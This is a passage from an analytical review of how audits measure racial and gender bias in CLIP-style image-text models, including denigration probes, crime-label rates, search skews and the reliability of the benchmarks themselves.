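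Hirota and colleagues report that minimal alterations changed scores by up to 43%, with the largest change coming from weak blurring with ViT-B/32 on PHASE. Strong blurring changed scores by 51%. These percentages can overstate the overall shift. For another model, CoCa, the reported change on PHASE is 30%, although its average score rose only from 0.200 to 0.209. The researchers probably averaged the sizes of separate changes, so rises and falls added up instead of partly cancelling.

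They conclude that current benchmarks measure responses to such features "rather than" gender bias. The features do affect the scores, but every average score stayed well above what a random order would produce. The experiment also masked only 30% of objects, so it cannot show how much of the score would remain if all of them were masked. Their advice to publish a sensitivity figure beside each bias score is sound, especially when models have similar scores. On COCO-gender, for example, ViT-B/32 scored slightly lower than ViT-L/14 on the original photographs but clearly higher after strong blurring.

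### Prompt wording and averaging

The wording of a prompt can also create or hide a difference. *PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much CLIP's search results change when a caption is reworded but keeps its meaning. It used captions from SocialCounterfactuals, such as "A photo of a young female academic".

| Change to the caption | Share of the top 100 images that stayed |
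|---|---|
| "an image of" became "a picture of" | 89% |
| "an image of" removed | 79% |
| One demographic word replaced with a synonym | 70–74% |
| Both demographic words replaced | 63% |
| Whole caption paraphrased by a language model | 64% |

Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, so some of these changes are reasonable. Schlegel and colleagues also report correlations below 0.04 between the full rankings. These correlations are hard to reconcile with such large overlaps, so the overlaps are the safer evidence.

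The overlap measures how stable the results are, not how biased they are. If a search returns 70 women and 30 men, replacing 11 pictures could leave anywhere from 59 to 81 women, and replacing 36 could leave anywhere from 34 to 100. The number of women could also stay at 70, so the auditor has to recalculate the bias score for each wording.

Studies of language models have tested the effect of wording directly. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reworded test sentences without changing their meaning, and the resulting changes in measured bias ranged from an 81% decrease to a 162% increase. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded a test of geographic bias for two current language models and found no sign that the original wording had made either look less biased. However, reversing the rating scale raised the rate at which GPT-6 Luna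 refused to rate the intelligence of a place's residents from 10% to 61%. CLIP-style models cannot refuse, so a change of wording can only affect their scores.

Auditors usually account for the effect of wording by averaging over several templates. Hausladen and colleagues averaged the similarities from four templates, while Howard and colleagues averaged the text vectors and compared each image with the result. Both methods produce the same ranking of images if the text vectors have equal length before averaging, because the second method's scores are then the first method's scores divided by the same number for every image.

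Averaging reduces the influence of any one phrase, but it can hide differences between templates. If two templates favour women and two favour men by the same amount, the average shows no gap, while the separate results show that the model's preference depends on the phrasing. Averaging also does not correct for a badly chosen adjective or an incomplete list of labels, such as one that includes crime words but not "child".

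### Errors in the labels

Wrong group labels usually make a difference look smaller. Suppose the 12 faulty images among Howard and colleagues' 100 images labeled as Middle Eastern women all show men, and a model labels 10% of men and 2% of women "criminal". The measured rate for women would be about 3%, and the relative gap would fall from 4.0 to 2.4.

Labels can also exaggerate a difference if annotators favour people who fit a stereotype. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, trained a separate race classifier on each of four face datasets, including FairFace, and compared the classifiers' predictions. The datasets had equivalent category names but different boundaries between categories. The classifiers agreed most often that a person labelled White was White when that person was blond. A test restricted to faces that everyone labels the same way may therefore compare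 stereotypical examples of each group.

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023) explains that self-reported labels suit a different question from onlookers' labels, so self-reported labels cannot correct such errors.

### Four checks

An auditor who finds a gap larger than chance would produce can test its cause in four steps.

1. **Vary the prompt.** Repeat the test with several templates and at least one synonym for the trait, and report each result beside the average. A gap that keeps its direction and rough size is not an accident of one phrase.

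2. **Subtract the neutral prompt.** Do this for each image, using the same template without the trait word. If the gap remains, a better general match between one group's photographs and the word "person" cannot explain it. Keep the raw result as well if the model will rank search results.

3. **Hold expression and scene constant.** With synthetic images, compare versions that differ only in the group attribute. With real photographs, compare smiling women with smiling men in similar settings, and match the other demographic attributes too, as *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* does for race and age when comparing genders. A gap that survives does not come from the features that the auditor matched, though it may come from others. Matching on too much can hide bias: if a model penalises long hair, comparing only people with equally long hair removes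 a penalty that falls mostly on women.

4. **Repeat the test on a second image set.** Choose one with different sources and annotators. Agreement makes it unlikely that the quirks of one collection produced the result. In the retrieval tests by Hausladen and colleagues, Asian faces exceeded their target share and Black faces fell short of theirs in CausalFace, FairFace and UTKFace alike. White faces fell well short in CausalFace, met their target in FairFace and slightly exceeded it in UTKFace, so a claim about them based on any one of the three would be unsafe.

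## What audits have found about race

The earliest race results come from OpenAI's denigration probe. The probe's design matters as much as its results, because three later studies repeated it with changes and got widely differing results.

### OpenAI's denigration probe

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 model assigned each of 10,000 FairFace images one of 21 labels: 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime labels and four animal labels. Agarwal and colleagues reported these rates by race. The last column adds the rates for the two kinds of harmful label, crime and animal, which don't overlap because each image received only one label.

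| Race label in FairFace | Crime label | Animal label | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% | 30.8% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% | 30.4% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% | 32.0% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% | 21.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% | 6.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

Black faces received animal labels almost twice as often as Indian faces, the group with the next-highest rate, and 2.6 times as often as White faces. The 95% interval for Black faces is 12.6% to 16.4%, so chance does not explain the gap. If the sample had the same racial mix as FairFace's validation split, Black people made up about 14% of the faces and about 40% of those with an animal label. The same error occurred in a product in 2015, when Google's photo app labelled pictures of Jacky Alciné and a friend, both Black, as "gorillas" (Birhane, Dehdashtian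 and colleagues, 2024, *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*).

Crime labels followed a different racial pattern. The model gave them to about a quarter of White and Indian faces, a sixth of Black faces and almost no East Asian faces. When both kinds of label are combined, the rates for Black, White and Indian faces are nearly equal, so an auditor who reported only the total would miss that the type of insult differed by race.

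Later accounts of the probe may omit the White and Indian rates. Birhane and colleagues, for example, mention only Black faces. They also wrongly state that the 14% covers all seven harmful labels, when it covers only the four animal labels.

CLIP probably gave White faces crime-related labels so often partly because the race labels fit those faces poorly. In OpenAI's test, CLIP identified race correctly for 58% of White faces and 91% of all others. Poorly fitting race labels do not explain the rate for Indian faces, and nobody has tested what does.

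### How the repetitions changed the test

*DataComp* (2023) introduced a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs for comparing ways of building training datasets. It ran the probe on two of its best models. One was trained on a filtered part of the pool, with people's faces blurred. The other was also trained on data from four outside sources, in which faces were not blurred.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) ran the probe on photographs from the Chicago Face Database instead, testing three ViT-L/14 checkpoints, including OpenAI's. The 2024 study by an overlapping team used the same photographs and labels to test 14 OpenCLIP checkpoints.

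| Study | Photographs | Harmless labels | Harmful labels | Rates by race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | 10,000 from FairFace | 14 race-gender labels | 3 crime and 4 animal labels in one list | Crime and animal |
| *DataComp* | FairFace and UTKFace | Race-gender labels | Crime and animal labels in separate lists | Crime and animal |
| Birhane and colleagues, 2023 | 597 from the Chicago Face Database | "human being" | The same 7 in one list | "Criminal", for Black men and women only |
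| Birhane and colleagues, 2024 | The same 597 | "human being" | The same 7 in one list | "Criminal", for 8 race-gender groups |

Each change affects the rates. Splitting the harmful labels into two lists can raise the rate for each kind but not lower it, because crime and animal labels no longer compete for the same faces. A model with the same associations would therefore look somewhat worse in DataComp's version than in OpenAI's.

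Replacing the race-gender labels with "human being" has a much larger effect. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which was tested both ways, gave a harmful label to roughly a fifth of the FairFace images but to 87% of the Chicago portraits in the 2023 study, most often "suspicious person". The phrase may fit portraits badly in general, since photographers seldom caption a portrait "a photo of a human being".

The photographs changed too, so the labels may not account for the whole increase. Everyone in the Chicago images wears the same grey T-shirt and faces the camera with a neutral expression against a plain white background. This removes many differences between groups, but it also makes the pictures look rather like police photographs, which could raise the rate of crime-related labels for everyone.

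Changing the harmless labels can even reverse which of two groups receives a harmful label more often. In an invented example, a Black man's portrait scores 0.27 for "Black man" and 0.24 for "criminal", while a White man's scores 0.22 for "White man" and 0.23 for "criminal". With the race labels, the model classifies only the White man as a criminal, although "criminal" scores higher for the Black man's portrait. If "human being" replaces the race labels and scores 0.235 for both men, the model classifies only the Black man as a criminal.

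OpenAI's version therefore tends to hide crime associations for groups whose race the model recognises easily and exaggerate them for groups whose race label fits badly. The version with "human being" treats the groups more evenly, so it is the better test of which group a crime word fits best. Its overall rates mean little because they depend on how well one odd phrase describes a portrait.

### Few animal labels, and no stable order for crime labels

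The two DataComp models almost never chose an animal label. The text gives a maximum of 0.1% in any group, although the results show 0.2% for White faces in UTKFace. Face blurring cannot be the whole reason, because the model trained with unblurred faces did no worse. Crime words were not offered alongside the animal labels, so these low rates are good evidence that the two models do not share the fault OpenAI found in its own.

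Birhane and colleagues also found scores near zero for the animal labels in all the LAION-trained models, although they then write that the models labelled people as animals, which contradicts those scores. The exceptions seem to be individual portraits. ViT-B/32 trained on the smaller LAION dataset appears to have labelled one Black man "gorilla", one Black woman "orangutan" and one Latina woman "chimpanzee". The near-zero scores are less reassuring than DataComp's because the list of labels also included "criminal" and "suspicious person". Those labels could have outscored an animal label even if the model also matched the animal label too closely to a face.

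Crime labels remained common in DataComp's models, but the groups changed places. The table compares the rates on FairFace with OpenAI's.

| Race label in FairFace | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | DataComp, faces blurred | DataComp, outside sources added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 4.4% | 18.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 24.3% | 16.8% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 8.8% | 21.5% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 14.3% | 22.9% |
| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
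| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 7.4% | 35.3% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 8.6% | 30.9% |

On FairFace, White faces had the highest rate of crime labels in two of the models and the lowest in the third. Southeast and East Asian faces had the lowest rates in OpenAI's model and the highest in the DataComp model with outside sources. On UTKFace, that DataComp model gave crime labels to 13.2% of Asian faces, compared with 12.8% of Black faces and 15.2% of Indian faces. The high Asian rates on FairFace may therefore depend on its pictures or on its separate labels for East and Southeast Asian people.

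These models give some support to the idea that crime words are chosen more often when race labels fit an image badly. On FairFace, the model with outside sources was worse at telling White faces from non-White ones (76.5% correct, against 86.4% for the other model). Averaged across the seven groups, it also chose crime words for 24% of images, against 13%. On UTKFace, the two models recognised race equally well, and their average rates of choosing crime words were much closer, at 14% and 11%. Two models are too few to establish the cause, but an auditor who uses this version of the probe should publish how accurately the model recognises each race, so that readers can check whether poor recognition may be affecting the results.

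### Scaling LAION from 400 million to 2 billion pairs

In 2023, Birhane and colleagues tested whether a larger training dataset makes the bias worse. They compared OpenCLIP models with the same architecture trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. For ViT-L/14, moving to the larger dataset raised the share of Black men whose top label was "criminal" from 14% to 77%, and the share of Black women from 21% to 41%.

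The size of the increase depends on the scoring method. The model's average probability for "criminal" on Black men's portraits rose about threefold, from 0.22 to 0.65, while the number of portraits with "criminal" as the top label rose more than fivefold. Counting top labels ignores how close the other labels' probabilities were, so it exaggerates changes in models whose leading labels were already nearly tied.

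The 2024 study added two smaller architectures and gave rates for all eight groups. Each cell shows the share of portraits labelled "criminal" by the model trained on LAION-400M, then by the one trained on LAION-2B.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 89% → 49% | 99% → 80% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 84% → 38% | 98% → 51% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 63% → 27% | 89% → 33% | 8% → 61% |
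| Asian men | 42% → 10% | 89% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 44% → 33% | 81% → 8% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 21% → 14% | 16% → 1% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 13% → 21% | 9% → 1% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 7% → 2% | 11% → 0% | 0% → 7% |

With more data, the rates rose in the large architecture and fell in almost every case in the small ones. The study's most consistent finding is that Black men still had the highest rate among men in all six columns of results, and Black women the highest among women. For ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, 72 of 93 Black men and 57 of 93 White men received the label, a difference that chance would rarely produce. The gaps between groups with neighbouring rates are less certain, and the difference between Black and Latino men could easily be chance.

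The increases of "65% and 69%" that the paper's summary reports for Black and Latino men in the large model are in percentage points. The rates rose about sixfold and 37-fold, respectively. The decreases of 20% and 47% that it reports for the smaller models are also in percentage points, and they apply only to ViT-B/32. The summary's figures for how often the large model labels faces "criminal" (77% of Black, 71% of Latino, 61% of White and 28% of Asian faces) apply only to men, although it presents them as figures for all faces.

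*Scaling Generative AI Datasets Disproportionately Scales Racist Outputs*, the Mozilla Foundation's 2024 press release about the study, opens with the claim that a larger dataset makes a model more likely to classify people of colour as criminals. However, the study found the opposite for the two smaller architectures.

A deeper problem with the ViT-L/14 result is that many of the portraits only moved between "criminal" and "suspicious person", which are both crime labels. The next table gives the change for each label in percentage points. The other five labels did not change.

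| Group, ViT-L/14 | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

When these two labels are counted together, as OpenAI did, the larger dataset left the rate almost unchanged for Black men and slightly lowered it for Latino men. The rate rose most for White women, by 56 points. Across all 597 portraits, the harm rate rose from 81% to 91%, and women account for the whole net increase.

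The switch to "criminal" is a change for the worse because it is the graver accusation, but it does not show that the model previously classified Black men as innocent. Apparent improvements should be read with the same caution. With the larger dataset, the rate at which ViT-B/32 labeled Black women "criminal" fell by 69 points, but the rate for "suspicious person" rose by 62.

One comparison also mixes architectures. In the first table, the ViT-B/16 rate for Black women falls from 44% to 33%, but the study's breakdown of changes by label shows it rising by 9.6 points. The published percentages correspond to whole numbers of people only if the LAION-400M rates for ViT-B/16 pool four checkpoints, two of them from a slightly larger design. The breakdown appears to compare single checkpoints, so it is the fairer test of the dataset.

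Birhane and colleagues attribute the increase in the large model directly to dataset scaling, but the evidence for this is thin. LAION-2B differs from LAION-400M in more than size, since its creators lowered the minimum image-caption similarity from 0.30 to 0.28. The checkpoints also differ in batch size and training length, and there is only one LAION-2B run of ViT-L/14. The 2023 study did find more hateful text in the larger dataset, where a hate-speech detector flagged 0.344% of sampled captions, compared with 0.298% in the smaller one. But most rates fell in the smaller architectures, which learned from the same captions.

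Birhane and colleagues warn that changing the labels, template or architecture would allow "trivially flipping the results to favor another narrative". They propose repeating the probe with rephrased templates, alternatives to "human being" and other facial expressions. Other scaling studies measure different things. In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, for example, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) examined first impressions of faces.

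In the 2024 paper's preliminary checks, a face's match with "criminal" correlated strongly with its width relative to its height and with the prominence of its cheekbones. If further tests confirm this, the models may have learned something like physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from facial features. Testing faces that vary in shape within each race would show how much of the racial gap is due to these features.

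The team also gave ViT-L/14 eight race-gender labels and no harmful ones. OpenAI's checkpoint labelled 23 of the 56 Latina women "Asian woman". The LAION-400M model made this error for seven Latina women and the LAION-2B model for ten, while the count for Latino men rose from four to six. The paper presents this as another bias that worsens with scale, but the two increases total five people.

### So-B-IT: which words fit which faces

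Association tests take one word at a time, so labels don't compete with each other. They measure whether the word matches one group's faces better than everyone else's. Hamidieh and colleagues ran these tests with the words in So-B-IT and the faces in FairFace's training split. Their most detailed results are for an OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 model trained on LAION-2B. The effect sizes in the table are C-ASC scores.

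| Group | Top crime and justice word | Effect size | Strongest word in any category | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | psychopath | 0.32 | attorney | 0.87 |
| Black | felon | 0.37 | porter | 0.48 |
| Latino | gang-related | 0.20 | undocumented | 0.64 |
| Middle Eastern | terrorist | 1.05 | terrorist (as a political word) | 1.11 |
| East Asian | abnormal | 0.40 | oriental | 1.14 |

The link between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces stands out because it is strong and the word does not refer to an ethnic group. If the similarities are normally distributed with equal spread, an effect of 1.05 means that about 85% of Middle Eastern faces match the word better than the average face from the other groups does. For "felon" and Black faces, the figure is about 64%. "Oriental" has a slightly larger effect than "terrorist", but it is an old-fashioned and often offensive word for East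 Asian people, so part of the match comes from the word's meaning.

"Terrorist" scores 1.05 under crime and 1.11 under politics. The paper does not explain the difference, which could come from using two versions of the prompt.

Some of the effect comes from gender, since "terrorist" also fits men much better than women (0.75) and FairFace's Middle Eastern faces include more men than women. If the training split has the same gender mix as the validation split, this accounts for only about 0.12 of the 1.05. Beards, head coverings and expressions could account for more of the effect. Hamidieh and colleagues overlook such features when they argue that only the model's bias can explain an association if a picture contains only a face. The CausalFace experiment controlled for expression, but it has no Middle Eastern faces.

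Another possible explanation is the captions in the training data. The top religious word for Middle Eastern faces was "jewish", with an effect of 1.08. Both words are common in news about the region, so the model may have learned to associate them with pictures from there. The link would be just as harmful in a system that screens travellers.

The result appeared in more than one model and on more than one measure. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, trained on different data, also matched "terrorist" and "barbaric" most strongly with Middle Eastern men, and "ambitious" and "rich" with East Asian faces. In a search for "terrorist", most of the top 100 images showed Middle Eastern men.

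For Black faces, the leading words included "ghetto" (0.42), "underrepresented" (0.39) and "welfare-dependent" (0.20). These are recognisable stereotypes, but the effects are modest. Relative to other faces, "felon" is associated with Black faces about as strongly as "psychopath" is with White faces. But each is only the top word in its category, and the paper's main results do not include scores for "felon" with White faces or for "criminal" with any group, so they cannot be used to confirm the order that the Chicago portraits produced.

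Across the four models the team tested, search results were most racially uneven for religion, politics, and education and wealth, rather than for crime. Among the occupations the team illustrated, the search for "CEO" returned White men, while searches for other jobs returned few White people of either gender.

### Who counts as a person, and who as American

Markedness tests suggest that CLIP treats White people as the default. It scores "a photo of a person" above a prompt naming the race far more often for White faces than for Black or Asian ones. Wolfe and Caliskan first reported this kind of gap, and Hausladen and colleagues later found it too.

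The raw similarity scores suggest that the gap arises because "White" fits White faces badly, rather than because "person" fits them especially well. On neutral prompts alone, Asian women rather than White people scored highest in CausalFace, and Black men scored lowest. OpenAI's model also had trouble recognising White faces as White, which supports this explanation. Captions that seldom mention whiteness would explain both results.

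The low score for Black men is a separate concern because a search for "a photo of a person" would tend to rank photos of them below photos of everyone else, regardless of how the model treats the word "White".

Wolfe and Caliskan also reported that CLIP-style models associate White faces with being American more strongly than they do Asian, Black or Latino faces. Nationality is not visible in a face, so the pictures do not justify the difference. This bias may have the same origin as markedness, if writers call some people "Asian American" and others simply "American".

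Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan tested CLIP on mixed-race faces made by blending photographs of two people. According to Hamidieh and colleagues, CLIP tended to assign these faces to the minority or disadvantaged group. Sociologists call this pattern hypodescent. In the United States it had legal force as the "one-drop rule", which classed anyone with known African ancestry as Black.

A weak match for the word "White" could produce hypodescent without any further bias. In an invented example, "Black person" scores 0.24 on a Black face and 0.20 on a White one, while "White person" scores 0.18 and 0.22. If the scores change evenly as one face turns into the other, the halfway face scores 0.22 for "Black person" and 0.20 for "White person", so the model labels it Black. The label is just as consequential in that case, but the results on blended faces may reflect the same fault that the markedness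 test found, so they should not count as independent evidence of a second one.

### Findings that recur and findings that rest on one study

The weak link between White faces and the word "White" has the broadest support. Different teams found it in race recognition and in comparisons with a neutral prompt, and the hypodescent results are consistent with it. The claim about American identity is supported only by the work of one pair of researchers.

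All the repetitions of the denigration probe also found that CLIP-style models readily attach crime words to ordinary portraits. No race receives these words most often in every audit. Black faces ranked highest for "criminal" across three architectures and two training datasets, but that result comes from one team, which used one set of 597 portraits and one list of labels. When the list includes race labels, White or Southeast Asian faces can rank highest instead.

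The finding that Black faces were given animal labels comes from one OpenAI model. Later models mostly avoid this error, but nobody has shown whether the difference is due to better training data, different photographs or something else. Because comparing Black people to animals has a long history as a racist insult, even an error rate of 0.1% would matter in a photo app with millions of users.

The association between "terrorist" and Middle Eastern faces appears in two models and under two measures, but all the evidence comes from one team and one collection of faces. The evidence in CausalFace that CLIP's judgments of Black women are unusually extreme also comes from one team and one collection of faces. The obvious next step for the "terrorist" association is to test it on Middle Eastern faces matched with other faces for gender, beards and expression.

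A more informative repeat of the crime-label test would use OpenAI's list and the "human being" list on the same photographs and checkpoints, and report "criminal" and "suspicious person" both separately and together. Publishing the raw similarities would also let other researchers calculate the results for any list drawn from the same labels.

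## What audits have found about gender, alone and combined with race

Agarwal and colleagues report that the model in OpenAI's denigration probe also differed by gender, giving a crime label to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female ones. With about 5,000 faces of each gender, that gap is too large to be chance. On the Chicago portraits that Birhane and colleagues used, models labeled men "criminal" more often than women of the same race in 21 of 24 comparisons. The three exceptions all come from one checkpoint, which labeled most of the men "suspicious person" instead. The link between crime words and men is therefore more consistent across audits than any ranking of races.

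### Which labels members of Congress received

Agarwal and colleagues also ran CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, following a test that Schwemmer and colleagues had devised for commercial image taggers. For each photograph, they kept every label whose probability passed a threshold, not just the most probable label. They tried thresholds of 0.5% and 4%.

With a list of 300 occupations, the stereotypes that appeared depended on the threshold. At 4%, the leading labels for both genders included "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman". At 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

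A label at 0.5% is a poor match, since a model that spread its probability evenly over 300 occupations would give each one 0.33%. A product that shows only the top label would never display "nanny" beside a congresswoman. But a search ranks images even when all of them match poorly, so someone who searches an archive of politicians for "a photo of a nanny" would still get the closest matches, and those would probably show women.

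Given the second list, which was made up of commercial systems' tags, CLIP attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". When Agarwal and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.5%, the labels most typical of men became "suit" and "tie". "Executive" and "military person" were no longer on the men's list because they now appeared for women too. Words describing women's looks stayed uncommon for men.

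An auditor who used only the lower threshold might conclude that CLIP describes both genders by their appearance. One who used only the higher threshold would conclude that it describes women by their appearance and men by their work. Many of these tags are probably accurate, so the bias lies in which accurate tags the model favours. Tags about hair, for example, would also have been accurate for most of the men.

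In *Multimodal Bias*, Mandal, Little and Leavy (2023) tested which occupations CLIP associates with men and women. They collected 1,260 pictures by searching Google for "man" and "woman", rather than for occupations, in the main languages of nine world regions. CLIP ViT-B/32 then matched each picture to one of 100 occupations. The most frequent match for men was "chief executive officer", followed by "musician" and "hairdresser". For women, "beautician" and "housekeeper" together made up 43% of the matches.

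The search engine may explain part of this. If Google's results for "woman" include many pictures from beauty advertising, "beautician" is a reasonable guess. Mandal and colleagues also had CLIP choose among 308 personality adjectives, some of which are ambiguous. "Modest" was the top choice for women in the pictures from Arabic searches, where it may describe clothing. The top adjective for men across all regions was "meek", which does not fit the usual stereotype well.

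Their word-to-word comparison is harder to attribute to Google. In CLIP's text encoder, occupations closer to male terms such as "he" and "father" had higher median US salaries (a correlation of 0.68) and employed a smaller share of women (−0.78). The overall effect sizes are less dependable, because the paper's text gives 1.96 for occupations while its table gives 1.23 to 1.64.

### Searches that name no gender

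Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, took captions from COCO and Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs, and removed the gendered words. "A man with a red helmet", for example, became "a person with a red helmet". They then searched each collection with the neutral captions and scored the top *k* results:

$$
\text{Bias@}k=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{queries}}\frac{\text{pictures of men}-\text{pictures of women}}{\text{pictures of men}+\text{pictures of women}}
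$$

Bias@10 has a sign, unlike MaxSkew, and a positive value means more men than women. CLIP scored 0.26 on sets of 1,000 COCO images (about 63% men), 0.21 on 5,000 COCO images (about 61%) and 0.36 on Flickr30K (about 68%). For "a person is cooking", only two of the top ten pictures showed women.

The scores would show that CLIP favours men only if the collections held equal numbers of men and women, which is unlikely. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities* (2023), Melissa Hall (not the Hall of VisoGender), Gustafson and colleagues counted about twice as many pictures of men as of women in the part they used of Visual Genome, a similar collection. A random ordering of such a pool would score 0.33. Smith and colleagues still found a skew equivalent to about 60–40 on a balanced sample of COCO, but their measure does not record which gender it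 favoured.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on how many men and women are in the pool. Using the Google results that Kay and colleagues had collected for 100 occupations, they compared how similar the men's and women's pictures were, on average, to the job title. The typical gap was 0.011, in favor of either men or women. Because CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, a gap of that size triples the odds. "Telemarketer", "chemist" and "housekeeper" had some of the largest gaps, although pictures of male and female chemists may differ in more than gender.

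FairFace has nearly equal numbers of men and women, which makes a search test cleaner. Hamidieh and colleagues found that, across their four models, occupation words from So-B-IT produced by far the most gender-skewed results of any category. The OpenCLIP model was the most skewed of the four by gender and the least skewed by race, so one kind of skew can't be inferred from the other. The table lists the words that best fitted each gender in that model.

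| Category | Men | Effect size | Women | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | handsome | 1.19 | pretty | 0.68 |
| Behaviour | ambitious | 0.53 | bossy | 0.60 |
| Education and employment | rich | 0.62 | underrepresented | 0.21 |
| Crime and justice | terrorist | 0.75 | abnormal | 0.02 |
| Portrayal in media | barbaric | 0.43 | sassy | 0.71 |
| Occupation | delivery man | 0.95 | princess | 1.09 |

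With only two groups, a word's effect size for women is its effect size for men with the sign reversed. The highest score for women in the crime category is 0.02, for "abnormal", so no crime word fits women's faces meaningfully better than men's. This agrees with OpenAI's result, although the model, training data and scoring rule were all different.

Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that CLIP associates positive behaviour with men and negative behaviour with women. One pair of words, "ambitious" and "bossy", is weak evidence for this, and in the same table CLIP also associates men with "terrorist" and "barbaric". The results better support the conclusion that the model links men with both status and danger.

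Stereotypes of women can similarly combine good and bad. A model could match women's faces better with pleasant words and still return women first for subordinate jobs. These results would be consistent because pleasant words mostly concern communion, while jobs differ in status, which belongs to agency. Search results also depend only on the highest-scoring faces, so they can differ from an average over all faces.

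### Recognising objects beside men and women

The published version of Melissa Hall's study, *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups*, tested whether CLIP ViT-B/32 recognises objects equally well in pictures of men and of women. It covers 25,215 Visual Genome images and 408 kinds of object that each appeared in at least 50 pictures of each gender. The team ran the same test on Detic, which detects objects, and LSeg, which labels each pixel. Both use CLIP.

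All three systems recognised many objects better beside one gender than the other. They recognised neckties better in pictures of men, for instance, and other objects better in pictures of women. These gaps largely cancelled out, so the overall average showed little difference. The team repeated the test on COCO and compared the objects that both collections contain. For CLIP, 20 objects had a gap of more than five points in the same direction both times. For Detic, 15 did. The COCO test had only 1,412 images for 76 kinds of object, so the figure for any single object is noisy.

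Many of the gaps also matched associations in word2vec, an older model trained on news text without pictures. The three systems tended to recognise an object better beside men if its name was closer to male words in word2vec. Melissa Hall and colleagues suggest that vision systems may acquire social bias through language.

Other explanations are at least as plausible for some objects. Visual Genome's annotators applied the label "necktie" to halter swimsuits, which tie at the neck and which women wear more often. A model that has learned only the usual meaning of the word will miss them. Hair is often longer in pictures of women, which makes it easier to detect.

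The team's measure, average precision, can also create a gap because it rises with how common an object is. If 10% of the men's pictures and 1% of the women's contained neckties, a system that ranked pictures at random would average about 0.10 for men and 0.01 for women. Requiring 50 pictures of each gender does not remove this effect. The effect would also produce agreement with word2vec, because people write more often about men in neckties. Testing each object on samples where it is equally common among men and women would separate differences in frequency from differences in recognition.

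### Why VisoGender's two tests disagree

For some models, VisoGender's accuracy and retrieval tests favour opposite genders. The accuracy test has the model choose between "his" and "her", and the retrieval test has it search a balanced set of 20 pictures with a query that uses "their". The accuracy figures below are calculated from the averages and gaps that Siobhan Hall and colleagues report for pictures of one person.

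| Model | Men matched with "his" | Women matched with "her" | Men in the top ten for "their" |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85% | 99% | 58% |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-2B | 92% | 99% | 54% |
| OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | 70% | 97% | 56% |
| SLIP | 84% | 70% | 50% |
| DeCLIP | 90% | 84% | 58% |
| FILIP | 44% | 38% | 52% |

CLIP and both OpenCLIP models did better on women than on men in the accuracy test. The other three models, which were trained on the much smaller YFCC-15M dataset, did better on men.

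Siobhan Hall and colleagues conclude that all six models tend to retrieve men, but their figures don't fully support this. On average, SLIP's top ten results contained equal numbers of men and women. FILIP and the OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-2B retrieved slightly more men, but results varied so much across the 23 occupations that this could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for CLIP, DeCLIP and the other OpenCLIP model. The MaxSkew scores add little evidence of bias, because CLIP's MaxSkew@10 was 0.18 and a random order of ten men and ten women would average 0.15.

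CLIP can favour women in one test and men in the other because the accuracy test compares two captions for one picture, while the retrieval test compares many pictures for one caption. In an invented example, a male doctor's picture scores 0.240 for the caption with "his", 0.242 for "her" and 0.245 for "their". A female doctor's picture scores 0.225, 0.240 and 0.238. "Her" scores higher than "his" for both doctors, so the accuracy test marks the model right on the woman and wrong on the man. In the retrieval test, the man's picture ranks first for the caption with "their".

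CLIP's 99% accuracy on women is thus partly due to a tendency to choose "her" for anyone. It chose "her" for about 15% of men pictured alone and about 80% of male professionals pictured with a female client or patient. This tendency was unrelated to how many men work in each occupation in the United States, so it does not look like a stereotype about jobs.

### Matching random objects with "man" or "woman"

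A model can also lean towards one gender when nobody's gender is at issue. *CLIP the Bias* (2024), by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google, defines representation bias as a tendency of this kind. The team took 8,000 random pictures from ImageNet, a collection that consists mostly of animals and objects, and averaged the difference between two probabilities:

$$
\text{RB}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\left[p_i(\text{"man"})-p_i(\text{"woman"})\right]
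$$

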